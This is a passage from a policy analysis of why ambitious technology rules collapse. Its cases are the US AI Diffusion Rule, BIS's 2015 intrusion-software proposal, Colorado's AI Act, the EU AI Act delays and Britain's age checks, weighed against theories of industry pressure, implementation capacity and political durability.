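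People who blame a rule's collapse on its cost to industry may mean either that the rule cost too much or that companies would have defeated it whatever it cost. In the first case, the government learned that the cost was too high and had good reason to act on it. In the second, companies could bring down a cheap, well-drafted rule as easily as a bad one. Cost estimates that outsiders can check would help to tell the two cases apart, as would agreement that the cost was too high from people who had nothing to lose from the rule.

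### What companies said about the Diffusion Rule

Companies began lobbying before BIS published the rule. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024), an executive at the cloud company Oracle, called the draft an even worse idea than the Clipper chip. CCIA (2025) says that it and four other trade associations wrote to the Biden administration in December 2024. Freifeld reports in *Tech group urges US to halt rule that would limit global access* that a group representing Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also asked the administration not to issue the rule.

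The companies said a lot about lost markets but published few numbers. Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, wrote that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, but he supported the figure only with a link to a newspaper article. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of American chip revenue, sent BIS eleven pages of comments with no estimate of lost sales.

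SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centres, had better evidence. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found that most existing and planned AI data centre capacity was in the United States or the eighteen allied countries. They thought the rule might not reduce total chip shipments much, because companies would build more in those countries or leave foreign sites to the big American cloud companies. That is hard to reconcile with an 80% loss. They still expected Nvidia to suffer, because Chinese buyers would find it harder to get chips through other countries, which was the purpose of the rule.

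The country caps were nevertheless small compared with the industry's plans. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) values 1,700 H100s at roughly $40 million, or about $23,500 each. At that price, a country's three-year cap of 50,000 was worth about $1.2 billion, while Microsoft alone planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure in one year. Patel and colleagues calculate that the cap would have allowed only about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer, more powerful GB300s, so a company without BIS's approval as a data centre operator could have used it up with one large project.

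Other objections concerned how the rule worked. A chip may pass through several countries during manufacturing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association warned that BIS would count its computing power against each country's cap. In the association's example, chips with a real capacity of 0.9 million TPP used up 2.7 million TPP of the caps. The manufacturing exception may have solved much of this problem, since chips shipped without a licence did not count towards the caps.

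Glueck (2025), in *America Last?*, found what looks like a worse mistake. Companies with a universal authorisation had to meet FedRAMP High, a set of security standards for American government data. One of those standards requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction, so Glueck concluded that no foreign data centre could qualify. If he read the rule correctly, BIS accidentally blocked the route it had created for trusted companies to build abroad.

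His arithmetic on the country limits is less convincing. He divided the 25% limit for all capped countries together by the 7% limit for any one of them, got about 3.6, and wrote that the rule shrank 143 countries to three and a half. That follows only if a company puts the 7% maximum in each country. A company that put 1% in each could have built in 25 countries.

### Which companies wanted the rule gone

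Companies' positions on the rule largely depended on how much it would cost them. Patel and colleagues found that Oracle was far over the limits for trusted companies. Oracle wanted BIS to withdraw the whole rule and start again with a public proposal. Microsoft was close to the limit only because of its plans in Malaysia, and it asked for less. It wanted BIS to drop the caps and stop ranking friendly countries in a second tier, but to keep the security standards for data centres. It also wanted Commerce to have enough resources to apply the rule.

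Microsoft could probably meet those standards more easily than a small competitor could. Patel and colleagues called the rule "regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon, and Google", meaning that it served the companies it regulated. Yet BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that Microsoft's president and Amazon's chief executive both asked for a rethink on the same day in February 2025. A rule can put a company's rivals at a disadvantage and still cost the company more than having no rule.

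In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic, which develops AI models and does not sell chips, asked the administration to preserve and strengthen the rule. It wanted to lower the 1,700-chip limit on orders without a licence, because smugglers could place several orders just under it. It also wanted more money for enforcement, and larger allowances for countries that signed security agreements. It warned that a delay would give Chinese companies more time to stockpile chips. But Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since it had little to lose from caps on foreign chip sales and the rule would have made it harder for some of its foreign competitors to get chips.

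The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, agreed with the companies that excessive controls would cut them off from major foreign markets. It still recommended keeping a version of the country tiers, with better treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland. Its analysis supports the claim that the rule as written was too costly, but not the decision to abandon it.

### The same objections failed in January and succeeded in May

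Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule before publication without success. Senator Ted Cruz said he and the senior Democrat on his committee had also urged Biden not to adopt it, according to MeriTalk. The expected costs hardly changed between January and May, so costs alone cannot explain why the government listened in May; the companies also needed an administration willing to agree with them.

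Biden's AI diffusion rule was a top target for both the Trump administration and companies, according to Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) observed that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seemed to have accepted the case made by the rule's critics.

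But the same administration was willing to hurt Nvidia. In April 2025, a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, it restricted sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge in a financial filing (Botros, 2025, *Trump’s chip restrictions could slash Nvidia’s revenue by 10%, Wedbush analysts say*). No company had published such a solid figure for the Diffusion Rule. Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* reports that the administration later assured Nvidia it would approve the shipments. The cost did not stop officials from imposing the restriction, though it may have been one reason they relaxed it.

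The October 2022 controls on selling chips to China also cost Nvidia business, but the government kept them when it dropped the Diffusion Rule. A heavy burden on a powerful company is therefore not enough to bring down a rule.

### The 2015 proposal on intrusion software

Security researchers, who had far less money than Nvidia, defeated an earlier BIS proposal. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to require licences for exports of spyware and internet monitoring systems. Human rights groups had campaigned against companies that sold such tools to repressive governments. Each member then had to write the agreement into its own rules, and BIS proposed its version on 20 May 2015.

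The proposal defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data or make the device run outside instructions. BIS planned to control the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, but not the software itself. Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* notes that exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, with few exceptions.

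The proposal could have burdened people who defend computers, because they use the same tools and knowledge as people who attack them. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's software. She writes a program that exploits the flaw to prove it is real, and privately sends the company an explanation. Published research was exempt from the proposal, but publishing the explanation before the company had fixed the flaw would help criminals. She might therefore have needed a licence to warn the company. Security firms that tested foreign customers' networks, or had engineers in several countries, could have faced the same problem every day.

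The proposed rule *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) drew 264 comments, about four times as many as the Diffusion Rule. Prominent critics included researchers and security companies, and civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2015) also commented. BIS said soon after the July comment deadline that it would rewrite the draft. Because the rule was only a proposal, BIS could abandon it without repealing anything.

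The definitions came from the international agreement, so BIS could not fully solve the problem alone. The United States asked the other members to renegotiate, and in December 2017 the members exempted reporting security flaws and responding to cyberattacks. In October 2021 BIS issued a narrower rule, which took effect in March 2022. It let companies send most of these tools to most countries without a licence but kept stricter limits on sales to certain governments, which was closer to the original aim of keeping spyware away from repressive states.

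Olson's theory fits this case only partly. The cost fell on a large number of specialists rather than a few companies, but many of them depended on this work and already knew one another. The dissidents the controls were meant to protect also had an organised defender, the campaign group Privacy International. Yet its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) conceded that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for research. Since a supporter of the controls agreed with the researchers' main complaint, the complaint was probably motivated by more than self-interest.

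### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law. According to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026), the law covered businesses that used "high-risk AI systems" for important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, insure them or rent them a home. It required them to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which means unfair treatment by an automated system on grounds such as race or sex.

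Businesses objected strongly to the Act, and Governor Jared Polis had reservations too. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, challenged the Act in federal court. LawFuel reports that the US Justice Department intervened and that a federal court issued an injunction. On 14 May Colorado repealed and replaced the Act.

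PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) summarises the law firm Mintz's analysis of the new law. The main duties it lists do not include the old Act's risk management programmes, annual impact assessments or duty of care.

| | Act of May 2024 | Replacement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | "High-risk AI systems" | Technology that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or similar outputs for decisions about people |
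| Role in the decision | A "substantial factor" | Must "materially influence" the decision, even if a person makes it |
| Main duties | Reasonable care against discrimination, risk management, annual impact assessments and disclosures | Notices, explanations of adverse decisions, correction of errors, human review and documentation by developers |
| Due to bind | February 2026, later June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

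The new law has nine categories of exclusions, including scheduling, fraud prevention, cybersecurity and marketing. It also focuses on decisions that go against someone. But Mintz considers it broader than the old Act because it covers more kinds of technology and applies to systems with less influence over a decision. A company that has a person approve every automated recommendation may still have to comply. So Colorado removed some of the most demanding duties but brought more systems under the law.

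In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked the state to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final implementing rules before making companies comply (Crenshaw, 2026). The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber replied that this promise would not bind him later. It also complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. Opponents of the replacement law are using the period before compliance to seek more time, much as they did with the previous law.

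Colorado does not fit the theory neatly because the costs were spread across all the employers, banks, landlords and hospitals that would have had to comply, not concentrated on a few companies. However, business associations already represented them, so they did not need to organise from scratch. Job applicants and tenants had less reason to organise, since most could not know whether an algorithm would wrongly reject them.

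It is also unclear how much the cost mattered. PYMNTS attributes the rewrite to industry criticism, constitutional challenges and the recommendations of a state working group. The lawsuit came only weeks before the repeal, so it may have been the final push, but legislators had been trying to revise the Act since the previous year.

### When an objection is correct

A company can have a selfish motive and still be right. If officials had dismissed every complaint about the 2015 proposal as lobbying, researchers might have needed government permission to report security flaws. Regulators often depend on the people they regulate for this kind of information, because nobody else knows the work in as much detail.

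But companies can also choose which facts to mention. Oracle had good reason to point out the problem with FedRAMP High, but not to explain that BIS could easily fix it with an exemption from the location requirement. BIS could likewise have told exporters to count each chip only once. These corrections would have left most of the Diffusion Rule in place, so the mistakes explain why BIS might have amended the rule but not why Commerce abandoned all of it.

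The companies can reply that BIS brought this on itself by issuing such a complicated rule without formally consulting them. In 2015 it published a proposal first, and critics found the problems before anyone was legally bound. But a longer process would have given Chinese companies more time to stockpile chips, which Anthropic reported they were already doing before the May 2025 compliance date. The Biden administration also had only days left in office when BIS issued the rule.

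The companies' influence is easier to see in what replaced the Diffusion Rule than in its collapse. The November 2026 rule exempts American-owned companies, which protects the foreign data centre business that Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied to save. However, BIS may have exempted American-owned companies because it judged them less likely to pass chips to China. The rule helped Nvidia less, since Nvidia now needs a licence to sell advanced chips to many Malaysian-owned customers.

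## The view that governments cannot carry out what they publish

A government can face down its allies and its companies and still find that it can't apply its own rule. For that it needs implementation capacity, which has several parts:

- People: officials who read applications, inspect sites and answer questions.
- Technical standards: documents that turn a general duty, such as "appropriate" accuracy, into something an engineer can test.
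- Data systems: records that show officials, for example, how many chips a buyer has already received from all its suppliers.
- Designated authorities: bodies with the legal power to supervise, certify or fine.
- Legal preliminaries: steps that other laws require first, such as notifying foreign governments or issuing a decree.

A staff shortage usually slows a rule down, but other gaps can stop it completely. Suppose a company makes software that recognises faces in a crowd. Under the EU's AI Act, it may certify the software itself if it follows official technical standards. If there are no standards, it must hire an outside assessor approved by a national authority. In a country with no standards and no authority, the company could not lawfully sell the product, however safe it was. The government would have to accept that or postpone the certification requirement.

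### The arithmetic of many agreements

The best-known version of this view comes from the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. Their 1973 book *Implementation* describes a federal programme that in 1966 promised Oakland, California, more than $20 million for public works and thousands of jobs for unemployed residents. Almost nobody opposed the programme, but three years later the agency running it had spent only a small part of the money and few of the jobs had been created.

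Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 agreements that the programme needed from federal officials, the city, the port and others. If each agreement has the same chance p of succeeding, and none affects another, the chance that all succeed is p^70. That is about 49% if p is 99%, and about 3% if p is 95%. A programme can therefore fail even if everyone involved is very likely to cooperate.

Elinor Bowen replied in a 1982 article, *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, that officials can try again after a refusal, or bundle several agreements into one negotiation. She also argued that agreements affect one another, because people are more willing to join a programme that is already succeeding. The table shows the effect of retrying and bundling on the same 70 agreements, assuming that a bundle of seven is as likely to succeed as a single agreement.

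| Chance of each agreement | One attempt at each | Two attempts at each | Ten bundles, one attempt at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 99% | 90% |
| 95% | 3% | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 49% | 35% |

A second attempt makes success much more likely, so Pressman and Wildavsky's figures greatly exaggerate the risk of failure for a government willing to try again. But trying again takes time, and a rule with a fixed compliance date may not leave enough.

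Agreements that depend on each other can also fail together. All 27 EU governments had to name authorities to supervise the AI Act. If each had an independent 95% chance of doing so on time, there was only a 25% chance that all would. Governments waiting for the same guidance from Brussels are more likely than this to all be on time, but also more likely to be late together.

### How the EU came to postpone its high-risk duties

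The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it has a listed use, such as sorting job applications or scoring borrowers, or if it serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device or lift. Companies that develop these systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy.

The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a company follows one, regulators must presume it meets the legal requirements that standard covers. Without a standard, a company has to decide for itself what "appropriate" means and defend that decision later.

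The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. According to the European Parliament, both bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on companies' quality management, came out in October 2026, two months after many of the duties should have started, and the others were still unfinished.

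The European Commission found that national governments were also late in naming both the authorities and the bodies that assess products. In November 2025 it proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards or other support were available, and no later than December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for products. Lawmakers dropped the link to readiness and made those deadlines fixed starting dates. The member states' governments gave their final approval on 29 June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

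In the resulting law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union blamed the delay on standards, guidance and national authorities that were not ready in time. It said keeping the August 2026 date would have risked significantly higher costs. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, a delay of sixteen months, and from 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of twelve months.

The delay will also exempt some systems long after it ends. The Act generally exempts a system from the high-risk requirements if the first unit was on the market before they began to apply, unless the developer significantly changes the design. The 2026 regulation confirms that the developer can keep selling units of the same model. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 may therefore be able to sell it for years without meeting the requirements.

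### What still started on time

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the change for a broad pause. The Act's original eight bans, on practices such as social scoring, were already in force, and most of its other rules started on 2 August 2026 as planned. From that date, developers of systems that generate text, images or sound had to mark their output as artificial, although systems already on the market had until 2 December. The EU also added a ban, effective 2 December, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

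Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the EU's changes to the AI Act "more cosmetic than real" and says that they only bought time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so late standards are probably not her main complaint. *EU AI Act implementation*, an article from the AI research project ALFIE, reports that some civil society groups objected for the opposite reason, that the EU was retreating from protections they had worked hard to win.

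Raposo's criticism is a little too harsh. The regulation lets assessors apply once for approval under both the AI Act and older product laws. It requires the Commission to publish guidance for makers of regulated products by August 2027, and directs it to give its AI Office enough permanent expert staff. But the regulation can't make the standards bodies work faster. With one standard published by October 2026 and fourteen months left, the EU could face the same choice again in 2027.

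### The British age checks that stopped over a missed notification

In April 2017 the British Parliament passed the Digital Economy Act, which required commercial pornography websites to check that visitors were at least 18. The government's chosen regulator was the British Board of Film Classification, which gives films their age ratings. After missing an earlier target, the government announced that the checks would begin on 15 July 2019.

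By June 2019 the regulator had published its guidance and companies were selling age-check services. On 20 June, Culture Secretary Jeremy Wright told Parliament that officials had failed to notify the European Commission of the guidance on what counted as an adequate check. EU law, which still applied to Britain, required governments to submit draft technical rules for online services and normally wait three months for objections. Courts could refuse to enforce a rule that a government had not submitted.

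Wright expected a delay of about six months, but in October his successor, Nicky Morgan, dropped the scheme and said a planned wider law on online harms would achieve the same aims.

The missing notification was enough to stop the rule in July, even though most other preparations were complete. Officials could have corrected the mistake by sending the document and waiting, so it does not explain why the government gave up in October. Between the two announcements, Boris Johnson had become prime minister, and his ministers preferred to deal with pornography through broader legislation. Britain began enforcing age checks in July 2025 under the Online Safety Act, eight years after Parliament first voted for them.

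### Could BIS have run the AI Diffusion Rule?

BIS was already stretched when it published the Diffusion Rule. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), its budget roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, to about $190 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that protects American communications networks and does not handle export licences. The part of BIS that processes licences and writes the rules had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the applications it handled rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023. Applications per position therefore rose from about 114 to 174.

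BIS had no long-term staffing plan. It had made one in 2016, but GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after 2017.

BIS's data systems were also poor. The Defense, State and Energy departments help review licence applications, but BIS sent them the applications through a different system from the one that held its own files. It stored background reports on foreign buyers on a third, classified site, and Energy officials did not always know that a report on a buyer existed. Officials in the reviewing departments told GAO that they had sometimes recommended refusing a licence just to trigger the dispute procedure, which would get them the full information.

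BIS also relies on a small number of officers at American embassies and consulates to check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. In fiscal 2025, these officers did about 88% of the 1,840 checks BIS completed in 73 countries, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS had roughly a dozen of them, so each would have averaged more than two checks a week, often in several countries and for every kind of controlled product.

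| | Before January 2025 | After January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 585 funded positions, 52 of them vacant (2024) | About 500 people (January 2026) |
| Licence applications processed | 37,943 (2023) | About 30,500 (2025) |
| Average processing time | 38 days (fiscal 2023), 60 days (2024) | 62 days (2025) |
| Checks on buyers and shipments | 1,509 (2023) | 1,840 (fiscal 2025) |

*Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) is the source of the 2026 staff figure and also reports that several longtime officials had left. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that Commerce had lost about 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, and she was still asking how many people had left BIS.

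Warren also contrasted the 2025 average of 62 days with the 2023 average of 38 days and blamed the current leadership for the increase. According to BIS figures, the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, so nearly all of the increase came before the Trump administration took office.

But the official average covers only applications that BIS has finished processing, so it misses those that are stuck. Other evidence suggests that many are:

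- Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that in the first half of 2025, chip companies waited an average of 76 days for licences to sell to allies such as Canada and Japan.
- In early 2026 the think tank CSIS surveyed 31 exporters, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry. More than half reported average waits of over 180 days, according to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*.
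- US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years. Most of the companies surveyed said similar ones used to take one to three months.

Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer these surveys, as CSIS acknowledges about its own.

Some of the delay was deliberate. BIS put applications on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed policy, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). Several exporters told CSIS that BIS seemed to be holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders decided on a policy. Warren cited reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, was stalling applications to review documents himself. More licensing officers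 would not have fixed these holds. But a shortage of staff probably also contributed to the delay. In Export Compliance Daily's *US Export Licensing Has Almost Become Stagnant, Former Official Says* (2025), a former official blamed staff cuts, and exporters in the CSIS survey complained that BIS lacked people who understood semiconductors.

### How much work the worldwide licence requirement would have added

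The Diffusion Rule required licences worldwide, but its exceptions would have removed most of the paperwork. About 120 countries were each capped at 50,000 H100s over three years, and a buyer could receive 1,700 chips a year without a licence. If every capped country had used its full allowance in orders just above that limit, each would have needed about 29 licences. That makes about 3,500 in total, or nearly 1,200 a year. BIS handled about 30,500 applications in 2025, so on this rough estimate its workload would have grown by about 4%.

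The estimate is probably too high for approved licences, because many small countries would never have bought 50,000 chips and large buyers would have placed bigger orders. But it leaves out applications BIS would have refused once a country reached its cap, and small extra orders from buyers that had used up their yearly allowance.

At 174 applications per position, BIS would have needed about seven extra people to handle 1,200 more applications. But large chip orders are harder to review than most exports. If each took ten times as much work, BIS would have needed about 70 extra people, equal to nearly a third of its staff for licensing and rule-writing.

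Tracking chip shipments would probably have been harder for BIS than processing the licences. To enforce the limit on small orders, it would have had to add up what each buyer received from every exporter. It would also have had to keep a running total of licensed chips for each country, vet data centre operators, and check that they stayed within allowances that changed every quarter. BIS's partners could not reliably find its existing reports on buyers, so the agency would have struggled to do all this by May 2025. The rule could have covered the largest buyers first and the rest later, but it set a single compliance date for nearly all its requirements.

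### Whether unreadiness was the real reason

Any government that regrets a rule has a reason to say it isn't ready to enforce it, because saying so lets it postpone the rule without giving up its aims. The easiest way to test this excuse is to look at what else the government did.

The EU had real difficulty carrying out its rules. The standards bodies had missed both deadlines before the Commission proposed a delay, and the longest postponements were for the duties that depended on their work. Lawmakers also chose fixed start dates over a start that depended on readiness, which they would not have done if they had wanted to delay the duties indefinitely.

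But the EU had other options. The Act lets the Commission write substitute specifications when standards are late, and the Commission had not done so in time. The duties for general-purpose models started in August 2025 with a code of practice to guide companies instead of harmonised standards. Big technology companies had lobbied for more time, and German Chancellor Friedrich Merz had argued that too much regulation was holding back industrial AI, according to ALFIE. The new law also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach and into the machinery rules. Late standards alone do not explain that change. Unreadiness probably made some delay unavoidable, while pressure for lighter rules influenced the length of the delay and the other changes.

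The case is weaker for the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 a Commerce spokeswoman told Reuters that the rule was overly complex, overly bureaucratic and "unenforceable". That is a complaint about how the Biden administration designed the rule, not about a shortage of staff or systems at BIS. The BIS report on 2025 says the rule would have "suffocated the global AI industry" and alienated partners, and it describes licensing as fast. But an agency might not want to admit weakness, so its silence about staff proves little.

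The administration's later behaviour is stronger evidence against this view. In November 2026, after nearly two years of complaints about slow licensing, it extended chip licence requirements to five more countries and created new ones for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. If it had dropped the Diffusion Rule because BIS could not process the licences, we would expect it to have avoided adding more licence requirements.

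BIS's limited capacity to process licences could still cause trouble for the new rule. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The official average is 62 days, but most exporters in the CSIS survey said they were waiting 180. An operator that applied on the first day could therefore miss the deadline because BIS was slow, and BIS would then have to extend the deadline or penalise the operator for BIS's delay.

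## The view that the rules lacked lasting political and legal support

On this view, ambitious technology rules collapse because they rest on one office-holder's decision. A president or an agency can issue a rule without a vote in Congress, and a successor who dislikes the rule can undo it the same way. Even an agency with enough staff needs leaders who want to apply the rule, and an election can replace them.

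A rule can survive a later administration that opposes it if the law makes the rule hard to undo, or if the people who would lose from its removal are organised enough to defend it. Supporters of this view think the collapsed rules had neither protection.

### How hard it is to undo a rule

Repealing most American rules takes nearly as much work as adopting them. The agency has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it expected drivers to detach the belts. The Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 because officials had not explained why they didn't require airbags alone.

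Export controls are exempt from most of this. The exemption in the Export Control Reform Act, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), removes the requirements for advance notice and public comment, as well as the usual right to sue an agency for acting arbitrarily or delaying unreasonably. The President must notify one committee in each house of Congress before any change to the export regulations and explain it, but the Act does not require the committees to agree. People can still bring constitutional claims, as Daniel Bernstein did over encryption.

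The exemption is older than the 2018 Act. The previous export law had a similar one (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000), but it also stated Congress's intent that agencies should, where practicable, propose new controls before imposing them, with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment". The equivalent section of the 2018 Act has no such statement.

Under the 2018 Act, Nvidia could not have used the ordinary procedure to challenge the Diffusion Rule as arbitrary, and a supporter such as Anthropic could not have used it to challenge the decision to stop enforcing the rule. Undoing a rule may not require White House review either. The Bureau of Industry and Security classed its November 2026 extension of the Affiliates Rule's suspension as "not significant", although the extension kept a major export restriction out of force.

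| Measure | Who can end it | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | Sign another order |
| Proposed rule | The agency | Stop working on it |
| Export control rule | BIS | Have two committees told in advance and publish the change, after White House review if it is significant |
| Ordinary agency rule | The agency | Propose the repeal, take comments, publish reasons and defend them in court |
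| Statute | Congress and the President | Pass a repeal through both houses, usually with 60 of 100 senators agreeing to end debate, and sign it |

### Research on which policies last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them, and argued that a reform lasts if it changes who has a stake in the policy. Airline deregulation is his clearest example of a lasting reform. A 1978 law phased out federal control of fares and routes, and the agency that had set them closed at the end of 1984. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around large hub airports and new low-cost carriers had entered the market, so few companies wanted the old system back.

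The 1986 tax reform held up less well. Congress removed many tax breaks to lower rates, but it kept its power to grant new ones, and the groups that wanted them kept lobbying. Congress granted many more over the following years.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell examined every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. In *After Enactment* (2010), they found that changes in the party makeup of Congress strongly affected whether a programme survived and how much money it received. Programmes were at greater risk when the Congress in power differed from the one that created them.

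Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) found that political conditions, both when a major law passed and later, affected how soon Congress amended it. The study covered laws passed after the Second World War. Congress was more likely to amend those passed under divided government, when one party did not control both Congress and the presidency. Needing both parties' agreement may therefore make a law harder to pass without making it more stable. But an amendment can strengthen a law, so this is not direct evidence about collapse.

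Rules issued in a president's last months are repealed less often than their reputation suggests. In *After Midnight* (2005), Jason Loring and Liam Roth followed late rules from two outgoing administrations. Bill Clinton's administration left 43% of the first President Bush's late rules unchanged, and the second President Bush's left 82% of Clinton's unchanged. Each repealed fewer than one in ten. Jack Beermann's 2012 study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, helps explain why, because it found that most late rules are routine.

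Contested rules issued late in an administration are in more danger of being overturned. In 2017 Congress and President Trump used the Congressional Review Act's fast-track procedure to void 14 rules from the end of the Obama administration. Before that, Congress had used it successfully only once.

None of these studies was about export controls, which probably have fewer defenders than most of the policies studied. People who receive money from a federal programme will complain if it is cut, while few people see any direct gain from an export control.

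### The Diffusion Rule's short life under two presidents

BIS published the Diffusion Rule five days before a change of president, with compliance due nearly four months into the next term. It would have had to publish the rule by 22 September 2024 for the 120-day compliance period to end before the handover, and by about the start of August for the rule to avoid the fast-track procedure as well.

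Patashnik's theory fits what happened next. The rule could have created its own supporters, such as data centre operators that had paid for security approval and did not want to compete with operators that hadn't. But few companies could have applied for approval in four months, let alone built anything that depended on it, while the rule's opponents already knew what they would lose.

Members of the new majority also listened to the rule's opponents. Jenner & Block reports that seven Republican senators urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in April 2025 to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would drive buyers to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes.

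But the new administration kept the Biden administration's earlier chip controls on China and some other rules from January 2025. The law firm Steptoe judged at the time that ending the Diffusion Rule was a change of strategy rather than a broad retreat from AI export controls. The rule's late publication made it easy to drop, but doesn't explain why officials wanted to drop this rule in particular.

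The legal form explains even less about when the rule was repealed. BIS could have repealed it within weeks of its May 2025 announcement, without a proposal or public comments, but took eighteen months, a delay the Export Control Reform Act did not require. Officials may have wanted a replacement ready first, and they could not agree on one.

### A reporting rule that depended on an executive order

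A lesser-known BIS proposal gives this view some of its best evidence. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told Commerce to collect information from the developers of the most powerful models. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports. It would have covered American companies that were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

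- training a model with more than 10^26 computational operations;
- acquiring a computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with fast connections between its chips.

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the second threshold equaled roughly 100,000 H100s. Companies would have reported their training plans, their protections for model weights and their safety test results. BIS expected the proposal to affect at most 15 companies.

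President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and BIS never finished the rule. The rule was only a proposal, so its failure does not count as the collapse of a published rule, but the other explanations for such collapses fit it poorly. The proposal did not restrict sales to any foreign government, and writing reports would have cost large AI developers little compared with training their models. A small team at BIS could have read the reports from 15 companies.

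BIS had based the proposal on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. When Trump revoked Biden's order, BIS lost the President's instruction to write the rule, but it still had the legal power to do so because the Act remained in force. The risk of repeal was public before BIS published its proposal, as the Republican Party's platform had promised to repeal the order two months earlier, in July 2024.

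### Why a statute is not always enough

Statutes are harder to undo than most other rules, but a president can still decline to enforce them, as happened with the American law on TikTok. In April 2024 Congress required the video app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell its American business or lose access to US app stores. The measure passed in a package that won 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 17 January 2025. It took effect two days later. On 20 January President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he kept extending that order for a year, until a joint venture with mainly American investors took over the business.

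So a statute with support from both parties went unenforced from the start, much like the Diffusion Rule. But Trump could not repeal it alone, and the companies involved had to worry that a later government might penalise them. That kept some pressure on ByteDance to sell. A revoked executive order would have been less likely to do so.

Congress can also give an agency a power that the agency then doesn't use. In 2022, Congress expanded export control powers to stop Americans from helping foreign intelligence and security agencies that spy on dissidents and journalists. BIS proposed rules in 2024. The statute survived a change of president, but in August 2026 legislators were still asking Lutnick to finish the rules, in a letter released by Senator Wyden's office (2026).

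Vietnam's storage duty, Britain's age checks and the EU's high-risk duties had a similar weakness because each depended on someone else to complete it after legislators had voted. In Colorado, by contrast, the legislature itself replaced the AI Act.

### Collapses without a change of party

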